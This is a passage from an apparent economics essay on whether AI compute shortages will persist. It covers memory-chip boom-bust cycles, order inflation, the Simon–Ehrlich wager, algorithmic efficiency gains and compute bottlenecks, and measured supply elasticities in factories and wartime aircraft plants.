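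Vista did not bring the expected demand, and by April 2007 prices had fallen close to the cash cost of production. Most companies kept expanding anyway. This made sense for each company because the largest producer usually had the lowest costs, and a company that stopped investing might be the next to fail. Upgrading a factory lowered its owner's cost per chip but also added to the industry's output. Samsung, which was defending its lead, made 31 per cent more DRAM in the second quarter of 2007 than a year earlier.

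During 2008 the price of one standard product fell from $2.29 to $0.58, and some chips sold for less than the cost of their materials. The industry lost $8 billion in the first three quarters. The German company Qimonda filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. Elpida was rescued by the Japanese government that year but went bankrupt in 2012 with $5.6 billion of debt, and Micron bought it.

Earlier busts had removed many other producers. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* describes the usual spiral, in which a company with high costs sold too little to pay for the next generation of technology and so fell further behind. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

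The cycle continued over the next decade, although Lee had thought this consolidation would end it because three companies could hold back capacity in a way that many rivals could not. A glut after the pandemic cost memory makers more than $20 billion, Tunguz writes, and they processed up to 40 per cent fewer wafers. They also cut investment in new factories in 2023 and 2024, just as demand from AI was rising rapidly, and the shortage of 2026 is partly a result of these cuts.

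### Orders that exaggerate demand

The investors in the invented market saw true demand, but real chipmakers see orders, which customers have good reason to inflate during a shortage. If a supplier fills only half of each order, a customer who needs 100 chips asks for 200. When every customer does this, orders total twice the real demand, and the supplier builds to meet them.

Chip supply overshot demand after the pandemic. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a slump. When demand returned, chipmakers had given their production slots to other industries, and nearly finished cars sat in factories waiting for parts that cost a few dollars. CNAS estimates that this cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Buyers responded by ordering the same chips more than once and stockpiling them, and manufacturers expanded to meet what Seifert and Isaksson (2022) call phantom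 demand. The shortage turned into a glut over about three weeks in May and June 2022, when inflation, a lockdown in China and the war in Ukraine reduced spending on PCs and phones (The Hindu, *Computer chips face toilet paper hoarding moment as shortage turns to glut*, 2022).

Supply-chain researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect. The classic study looked at disposable nappies, which parents buy at a steady rate while orders further up the chain swing widely. EMSNow's *Smacked by the Bullwhip Again* lists gaming a shortage as one of the effect's four standard causes, along with repeated changes to forecasts, ordering in large batches and price changes.

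Memory buyers have the same incentive today. Kota Nosaka, the president of Micron Memory Japan, said in November 2026 that customers were receiving about half of the DRAM they requested, and he expected the market to tighten further in 2027 and 2028 (EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026)). Customers who know they will get half have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the real shortfall may be smaller than the unfilled orders. Something similar may have happened with servers, since brokers said in late 2026 that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had over-ordered (The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

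### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Economists who expect shortages to end often cite Paul Ehrlich's 1980 bet with Julian Simon. Ehrlich thought that a growing population would exhaust the world's resources and make them more expensive. Simon thought that high prices would lead people to find new deposits, better methods and substitutes. Simon let Ehrlich choose the goods and the period. Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, for ten years from 29 September 1980, according to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*.

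Simon and Ehrlich put a notional $200 on each of five metals. Simon would pay the difference if the bundle cost more than $1,000 in 1990, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the bundle cost less. All five metals became cheaper, and tin and tungsten lost more than 60 per cent of their value. Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

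Simon's timing helped him. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of them, and 59 per cent of the 25-year bets. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and got roughly an even split. But it sided with Simon because prices had changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel.

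Another criticism, made in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* (Lawn, 2010), is that prices measure how scarce one resource is relative to others, so they can't show whether the world is running out of resources in general. This matters for Ehrlich's fears about the planet but much less for compute, where the question is whether compute will become more expensive relative to other things.

The bigger problem with applying this evidence to compute is that we can't infer the supply elasticity from flat metal prices, since mining methods might have improved anyway. Metal prices also rose in many decades, which shows that supply can lag behind demand for ten years or more.

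Dwarkesh Patel thinks compute is a poor match for metals because its supply is less elastic, a large jump in demand is harder to meet, and buyers have fewer substitutes. Growth rates support his point about demand, since copper output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, whereas a leading lab's compute triples every year. But the price of computing on Nvidia's leading chips fell further between 2016 and 2022 than the price of any of the five metals in Simon's bet did in the 1980s, which supports Simon. Patel's forecast covers about three years and Simon's bet covered ten, so they could both be right.

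### Why suppliers hold back

Past busts have made chipmakers wary of overbuilding. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a disaster for the company. Stratechery notes that nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs are factories and machines, so its costs hardly fall when orders dry up. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release, which is a large part of why wafers are short now. The company also keeps some capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

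Cahn expected TSMC to keep building less than its customers ask for, because it would bear the loss from an empty factory while Nvidia bears much of the loss from a shortage. He saw the same reluctance among makers of generators, cooling systems and transformers, some of whom could hardly believe the size of the orders. Cloud companies responded by promising in advance to buy several years of output. These promises move the risk from the supplier to the buyer and are one of the few ways buyers can make supply more elastic.

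For supply to grow, a high price also has to reach the company that could build more, and often it doesn't. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said that anyone who could persuade ASML, which makes EUV machines, to sell one for $400 million could wait and resell it for more than $1 billion. If he is right, ASML charges less than half of what its machines are worth to buyers, so it has less reason to make more. He thought that $10 billion would get Carl Zeiss to expand its mirror production, but that someone would have to make a similar offer to every company in the supply chain.

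Caution can therefore keep the supply curve steep for much longer than it takes to build a factory. In the invented market, the cautious investors' capacity peaks only 2 per cent too high, but the price takes until year 10 to return to $1, while the bold investors push it below $1 in year 6. Caution also weakens the prediction of a glut, because suppliers who fear one build less, which makes it less likely.

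The memory industry's history is an uncertain guide to whether the supply of AI compute will overshoot. The memory makers that overbuilt in 2007 were fighting for survival against many rivals, while TSMC has no comparable rival. Stratechery argues that only the threat of losing customers to another manufacturer would make TSMC take more risk. But three companies dominated DRAM before the 2023 glut, and they still overbuilt. Overshoot therefore looks more likely in memory than in logic wafers.

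### When the new factories open

If this view is right, by about 2029 the price of a fixed amount of computing should fall back towards the cost of supplying it, even if buyers are spending much more than they do now. Wei said that most of the capacity from TSMC's 2026 investment would arrive in 2028 and 2029. The world's compute should also grow by more than the 1.7-fold a year that Dwarkesh Patel's breakdown implies after 2027.

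Forecasters disagree about memory, which should be the earliest test of whether supply catches up with demand. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible downturn in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). In July 2026, a rally in memory companies' shares stalled because investors feared oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

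Kang Kyung-soo, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects the prices of DRAM and flash memory to fall by 20 to 30 per cent in 2028 (황 2026, *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*). New SK Hynix and Micron factories start supplying memory in 2027, and expansions at Samsung and the Chinese company CXMT have their full effect a year later. Kang calls this a return to normal rather than a glut, because memory makers would send more of their output back to phones and cars. But his forecast also depends on weaker demand. The big technology companies now put more than 80 per cent of their operating cash flow into capital spending, up from less than half, and he thinks growth in that spending could fall to almost zero in 2028.

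Forecasts of a longer shortage come mostly from companies that sell memory or products containing it. Nosaka's new factory in Hiroshima won't receive its equipment until the second half of 2028, and the chief executives of SK Hynix and Dell have both said the shortage could last until 2030. These companies know their own building schedules better than any outside analyst, but they also benefit when customers expect memory to stay scarce, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices.

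The view would be wrong about AI if the factories ordered in 2026 were running by 2029, compute still sold for far more than it costs to supply, and the world's compute was growing no faster than 1.7-fold a year. It would also be doubtful if memory makers and TSMC earned very high profits for several more years without building much more capacity. Falling prices alone wouldn't confirm it. Rents on some Nvidia chips dropped in late 2026, for example, but the new investment can't explain the fall, because hardly any of the factories that chipmakers ordered that year can have opened by then.

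## The view that capability depends less on the amount of compute

The new factories may or may not end the shortage of compute by 2029. Some researchers think the shortage matters less than it seems, because AI developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls each year to a sixth of what it was the year before, a lab's models can improve quickly while its stock of chips barely grows. Compute could then stay scarce and expensive for years without holding capability back much.

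### How fast the compute requirement falls

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles efficiency. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

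GPT-2 was a weak model, though, and predicting text is only part of what people want from AI. Progress on harder tasks is difficult to track because models soon get nearly full marks on any given test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale, which can compare models that never took the same test. That scale became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper then uses frontier models' scores and estimates of their training compute to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, developers need about a sixth as much training compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

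Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of its training compute, so doubling the compute adds 4.5 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart. Doubling spending adds only 0.9 of a point if the supply elasticity of compute is 0.25, and 3.6 points if it is 4. A sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 11.6 points with no extra compute. These rough figures assume that better algorithms and more chips are interchangeable, which is disputed.

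Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. An older threefold estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues use in their calculations, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole training process. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025.

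The MIRI calculation fits a line through the models that had used the least training compute so far to reach a given capability level. If the first model to reach a level used compute inefficiently, the next efficient one looks like an enormous advance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak algorithms. The commenter expected that excluding them would give a figure close to the older estimates.

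The high estimate is still relevant to the cost of a fixed level of performance, which matters to a developer who only wants to match last year's best model. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, a training run that needed 10,000 chips would need 625 a year later. Even if the price of compute tripled over that year, the run would cost less than a fifth as much. A frontier lab gains much less, because it is trying to reach a level of performance that no earlier, less efficient training run has reached.

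### Training runs below 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He was responding to an OpenAI proposal that labs agree limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he published Anthropic's own pretraining loss figures. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)).

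An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at a third of that speed would finish 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Such a cluster has roughly half a per cent of the world's computing power in May 2026. Only a very severe chip shortage could stop a large lab from doing a run of this size.

Kaplan's data also include large gains in capability without any improvement in pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. If that index behaves like the public one, a fivefold increase in training compute would bring the same 10.5-point rise. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises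 tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, accounts for much of the difference. But reinforcement learning uses compute too, and Cunningham and colleagues include compute used after pretraining in a supplementary list of data they would like to have. Some of the gains that seem to come from better methods may therefore come from compute that outsiders can't measure.

The 10^26 figure is also incomplete. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But it covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He also guessed that Opus 4.8 had learned partly from a larger model. If so, the total for Opus 4.8 leaves out most of the compute used to train the larger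 model.

Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. His evidence therefore weakens the link between capability and the size of the final training run much more than the link between capability and a lab's total compute.

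### More work from the same computing power

Developers can also get more out of chips when they run finished models. According to Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Epoch AI attributes this mainly to newer chips. Because memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate answers, a new chip with much faster memory can serve more agents than the number of H100s it is counted as equivalent to.

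This result supports the first two views about as much as the third. Better hardware raises B in the spending rule, and it arrives only as fast as TSMC and the memory makers can deliver the new chips. But the result does mean that counting H100-equivalents can make supply look tighter than it is. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow, and extra capacity to run today's models doesn't by itself produce better ones.

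### Finding better algorithms takes compute

Algorithmic progress requires compute, because researchers test ideas by training models with and without them, and discard most of what they try. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You's estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. At that ratio, a final run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips would come with experiments that kept the same chips busy for another ten months.

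Whether a chip shortage slows the search for better algorithms depends on how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each needs the other.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a standard formula for them in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

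Y = [½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research work, all set to 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is below zero, they are complements. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ), a ceiling that no number of researchers can break while K stays the same. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

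| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Pace with 10 times the research work | Pace with 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |

Epoch AI's researchers argued that compute would hold back algorithmic progress, citing a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make algorithms improve less than six times as fast as today. Doubling compute would double that limit, so a lab close to it could speed up only by getting more compute. A steep supply curve for chips would then slow algorithmic progress as well as training.

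Nobody has measured this elasticity well for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, looked at how leading labs changed their mix of staff and compute as the relative cost of the two changed. Staff and compute are substitutes if labs shift heavily towards compute when it gets cheaper, and complements if labs keep roughly the same mix. The two inputs looked like substitutes when Whitfill and Wu counted research compute directly, but like complements when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models the compute could run. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

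AI systems that do research complicate this view, because they also run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab that replaces human researchers with AI is buying both its compute and its research labor from the same scarce supply of chips.

### Algorithms that need scale

Compute also affects how much a new algorithm helps. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. The best-known case is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM in 2017 and 2018. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over the LSTM grows as developers scale up.

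Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula,

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A and T both start at 100, so that C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 100 changes nothing. If T then triples, C rises ninefold, because the extra compute finally makes use of the better algorithms. A conventional estimate would see compute triple and capability rise ninefold, and would credit the difference to algorithms.

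If much of algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way, slower growth in compute would slow it too. Over three years, progress of 2.5-fold a year compounds to nearly 16-fold, while 1.5-fold a year compounds to only 3.4-fold.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a lab trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. The lab can remove the effect of scale by training a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that labs make such comparisons every few months,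 and that compute grows too little between them to inflate the result much. Only the labs have the measurements needed to settle this, and he asks them to publish the data.

Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, labs would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but finding such methods would take time, and nobody knows how many exist.

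### Getting more out of each experiment

Forethought replied to the compute objection by arguing that estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research. Economists based those estimates on cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could raise it by many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend towards an elasticity of substitution of 1, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter.

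Forethought also argued that research depends on experiments, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many tests of a given quality on the same chips. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's total compute for a decade, so the number of tests near that size that the world's compute could support has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This counts against the objection that only tests close to the size of the largest models are informative.

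The historical argument is the most persuasive part of the reply because it relies on past events. It isn't decisive, since fast growth in the labs' research staff and total compute over the same decade may have hidden the effect of a bottleneck. Forethought estimated that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute bottlenecks would take hold only after a great deal of progress. It put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

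AI systems could also save compute by choosing better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), which compares Claude's AI research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models released in 2025.

In the formula, choosing better experiments has the same effect as increasing K, the input that the objection treats as fixed. A lab whose researchers learned twice as much from each chip would in effect have twice the experimental compute, and the ceiling would rise too. But a win rate doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions save. The same judgement also may not work for methods that help only at the largest scale, where a lab can run few tests.

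Other evidence on AI research agents is less encouraging. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1 per cent. METR published these results in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

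Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI's contribution to research could keep algorithmic progress accelerating without growth in compute or staff. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so that 1 per cent more effort produces 1 per cent more efficiency. Each logarithmic unit of efficiency adds 6.5 points to the ECI. To sustain the acceleration, each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive while its ECI rose by 16 points. This works out to only about 9 per cent per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

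On these numbers, algorithmic progress still needed more people and more chips every year to keep accelerating. But the 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the researchers think the return has been rising. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly, so this finding doesn't show how much of the speedup would survive a chip shortage.

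### Where the three views part

All three views are compatible with a shortage of compute in 2026. Patel and those who expect supply to catch up disagree about how steep the supply curve is and how long it will stay steep. The answer may differ by input, since advanced packaging has already expanded a great deal while EUV machines could stay scarce for years. The two forecasts are hard to tell apart before 2028.

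People also disagree about whose compute matters. If experiments are as important as the sceptics think, a lab that outbids its rivals gets better algorithms as well as more chips, and a shortage would widen its lead over labs that can't pay.

If a lab's compute grows 1.7-fold a year for three years instead of threefold, the lab ends up with about a fifth as much as it would have had. At 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, its capability would be 11 points lower, a difference roughly equal to the gain from a year of sixfold algorithmic progress. The loss would be larger if slower compute growth also slowed algorithmic progress, and smaller if AI systems keep getting better at choosing experiments.

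## What economists have measured when industries run near capacity

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that compute will become much more expensive requires a supply elasticity of around 0.25, and the forecast that supply will catch up requires an elasticity that rises within a few years. Economists have estimated supply curves in other industries that ran short of capacity, including ordinary American factories, makers of industrial machinery and wartime aircraft plants.

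### How sharply supply curves bend

Economists can't find a supply curve just by comparing prices with output, because shifts in either supply or demand can change both. Carmakers sell more cars at a higher price when more people want them, but sell more at a lower price when steel gets cheaper. Only the changes caused by demand show the slope of the supply curve, and raw data mix them with changes caused by supply.

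Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar (2020), in *Convex Supply Curves*, therefore looked for changes in demand that an industry's own costs were unlikely to have caused. They used three sources of such changes in yearly data on 21 US manufacturing industries from 1972 to 2011. When a foreign country booms, the industries that export more than most to that country get extra orders. When an industry's main customers expand, they buy more from it, and if its product is only a small part of their costs, changes in its own costs probably didn't cause their expansion. When the dollar falls, American goods get cheaper for foreign buyers. The three gave similar results, although the exchange rate was statistically the weakest.

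The economists then asked whether the response depended on how busy an industry already was. They used the Federal Reserve's measure of capacity utilisation, which is output as a share of the most that existing plants could sustain on a realistic work schedule. They classed an industry as busy if its utilisation in the previous year was more than six percentage points above its own average, and as slack if more than six points below.

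When demand rose by 1 per cent, prices rose by about 0.6 per cent in busy industries and about 0.1 per cent in slack ones. Output rose half as much in busy industries as in slack ones. The supply elasticity η in the spending rule was around 10 in slack industries, just under 4 at the usual rate of utilisation and between 1.6 and 2.4 near capacity.

Their explanation starts with individual plants. A plant with spare capacity fills new orders at its usual profit margin. A full plant raises its price until orders match what it can make, and some of its customers switch to plants that still have room. As more plants fill up, customers have fewer alternatives and the industry's supply curve gets steeper. The curve bends more sharply when one plant's product is a poor substitute for another's. The bend should therefore be sharper for AI chips than for most manufactured goods, since a chip designer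 has almost no other supplier when TSMC is full.

The busy industries in these data were also under less strain than chip production is. In four decades, only one of the 21 industries, primary metals, ran above 100 per cent of its measured capacity, and only for two months in the winter of 1973–74. The estimates come from ordinary year-to-year changes in demand, which are far smaller than the growth in the labs' spending on compute.

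The headline figures also hold each industry's labour, materials and energy costs constant to isolate the effect of full plants. They therefore leave out some of the price increase in an AI boom, when demand for chips raises the price of memory and so the cost of making a chip. Without this control, a 1 per cent rise in output at the usual rate of utilisation raised prices by 0.69 per cent instead of 0.26, so η fell from nearly 4 to about 1.4. This second estimate is much less precise, but it better reflects the price increase a buyer of compute would face.

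New factories made little difference within a year. When Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar stopped accounting for growth in capacity, their estimate fell only from 0.26 to about 0.22. This is consistent with the expectation that chip supply will stay tight until 2028.

The economists also considered industries where prices move slowly. In these industries, a full plant turns customers away instead of charging more, so the official price understates the shortage. TSMC and Nvidia were in roughly this position in early 2026, when they hardly raised their prices. Because prices can understate shortages, the economists also measured the effect on output directly, and found the same bend.

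### Who gains when governments subsidise machines

Makers of industrial equipment resemble chipmakers more than the average factory does, because both sell long-lived machines to businesses that are expanding. Governments have often subsidised these purchases with an investment tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of a machine's price from its tax bill. With a 10 per cent credit, a $100 machine costs the buyer $90. But if manufacturers can't easily increase output, the extra demand raises the price and they get part of the subsidy.

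*Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee, 1997) found that a 10 per cent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 per cent. At the top of that range, a $100 machine costs $107, or $96.30 after the credit, so the buyer saves $3.70 instead of the $10 they would have saved if the price hadn't risen. Prices stayed higher for several years, and the workers who made the equipment also earned more. Goolsbee estimated a short-run supply elasticity of around 1.

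The price effect was largest for machines with long order backlogs, little competition from imports, or many buyers who could use the subsidy. AI chips have all three features, if a rush of spending by nearly every large buyer counts as a subsidy.

Other economists soon disputed the result. Whelan (1999), at the Federal Reserve Board, argued that changes in tax incentives had coincided with changes in equipment makers' costs. Once he controlled for those costs, he found no link between the incentives and prices, and concluded that the supply curve was probably flat.

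House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original data. But the result weakened when they used revised official figures, and again when they extended the period to 2009. In the new data, the effect on prices appeared or disappeared with small changes in method. They found that each percentage point of subsidy raised purchases of equipment by about 2 per cent and US production by about 1 per cent. They also cite Edgerton's 2010 study of the mid-2000s, when booms in housing, farming and oil raised demand for construction, farm and mining equipment. Output rose, but Edgerton found little sign of higher prices.

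The later studies are more persuasive about prices in the United States, because better data didn't support Goolsbee's estimate. They are weaker evidence about world supply, because about half of the extra equipment American companies bought came from abroad. The American figures therefore probably overstate how elastic supply would be in a worldwide boom.

Goolsbee later found, in *Taxes and the Quality of Capital* (2004), that companies used the subsidies to buy better machines rather than more of them. The estimated supply elasticity was again around 1. Buyers who trade up pay more per machine even if machines have not become scarcer.

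The table puts these estimates into the spending rule.

| Estimate | Supply elasticity (η) | Quantity after spending doubles | Price after spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US factories, slack | about 10 | 1.88 times | 1.07 times |
| US factories, usual utilisation | 3.8 | 1.73 times | 1.15 times |
| US factories, near capacity | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.54 to 1.64 times | 1.30 to 1.22 times |
| Equipment makers, Goolsbee's short-run estimate | 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
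| Needed for Patel's forecast | 0.25 | 1.15 times | 1.74 times |

The steepest measured supply curve is four times as elastic as Patel's forecast requires. The gap is smaller than it looks, because elasticity falls as plants fill up and nobody measured what happens when demand doubles within a year. But to bring compute's elasticity down to 0.25, either several inputs would have to be tight at once, or one input's supply would have to be almost fixed, as Patel thinks wafer supply will be. For example, if memory is a quarter of the cost of compute and everything else has an elasticity of 4, memory's elasticity would have to be below 0.07.

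### Aircraft plants that learned under pressure

In all of these estimates, extra demand moves producers along a fixed supply curve. Demand may also shift the curve if producers respond to a large increase in orders by finding better ways to work.

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to build them. The country was close to full employment when it entered the war in late 1941, but in 1944 alone aircraft makers built about twice as many planes as Roosevelt had called for.

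Researchers had long known that wartime plants got more productive as they built more aircraft. This didn't prove that the orders caused the improvement, because the military sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, addressed this problem using monthly records from 61 plants, covering 204 combinations of plant and aircraft model. He predicted the demand for each plant's fighters from the number of fighters that all the other plants built that month, and did the same for bombers and other broad types. The choice between fighters and bombers depended on military strategy and the course of the war, and little on any one factory's efficiency.

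Each extra 1 per cent of demand raised the average plant's productivity by about a third of a per cent. Productivity here means the number of aircraft a plant built from given amounts of labour and capital, adjusted for longer machine hours. In the year after a rise in demand, plants that had entered the war running close to capacity improved by 60 to 100 per cent more than the others. Ilzetzki thinks the nearly full plants had more to gain from new methods, because building another aircraft in a full plant with the old methods is very expensive.

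Busy plants moved from building aircraft almost by hand to production lines with interchangeable parts. Within six months of a rise in demand, they had also outsourced about 10 per cent of their production hours, while less busy plants didn't outsource more. Boeing's Seattle plant had been short of workers since early 1942, and many of its skilled craftsmen had enlisted or become supervisors. Its managers closed the central store for finished parts, kept only eight to ten days' supply in small bins, and divided assembly into smaller sections so that more people could work on an aircraft at once. Output per worker rose by 240 per cent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war.

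In the spending rule, this makes B partly a result of demand. Suppose that B rises by a third of a per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the quantity supplied. Then

Q = c · Q^(1/3) · P^η

where c stands for everything else that shifts the curve. Replacing P with E/Q and solving for Q gives

Q = c^(1/(2/3+η)) · E^(η/(2/3+η))

With this learning, doubling spending brings 21 per cent more compute instead of 15 when η is 0.25, and 52 per cent more instead of 41 when η is 1. Learning of this size helps, but it doesn't make a steep supply curve flat.

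Chipmakers may also have less left to learn. In an appendix to the published version, Ilzetzki (2024) notes that the aircraft industry may already have been about to adopt mass production, in which case the war only sped up the change. TSMC already runs some of the most refined production lines in the world. Data-centre builders and packaging plants are less mature, so gains like Boeing's are more likely there.

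Wartime incentives were different too. The government mostly reimbursed a plant's costs and added a fixed fee per aircraft, so a company that cut its costs didn't earn more. Despite wartime patriotism, about 6 per cent of workers were absent at any time and 4 per cent quit every month. But the government was the only buyer and could dictate quantities, whereas a company with market power that sells to many customers has a reason to limit output, because extra output lowers the price of everything else it sells. Shipbuilders and truck makers learned at similar rates during the war, but Ilzetzki knew of no study outside aircraft that tested whether the plants closest to capacity learned fastest.

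### A speed limit on output

Mason and Jayadev (2022), in *Rethinking Supply Constraints*, argue that the limit on an economy is better seen as "a speed limit, not a ceiling". Economists usually treat it as a ceiling, called potential output, set by the economy's workers, machines and technology. On Mason and Jayadev's view, producers can reach almost any level of output given enough time, but buyers can change their spending much faster than companies can reorganise production. Extra demand therefore raises prices while producers adjust, and afterwards costs may be the same as before or lower.

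They give a simple formula for capacity that follows demand:

Y*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + g) · (Y*ₜ + α · (Yₜ − Y*ₜ))

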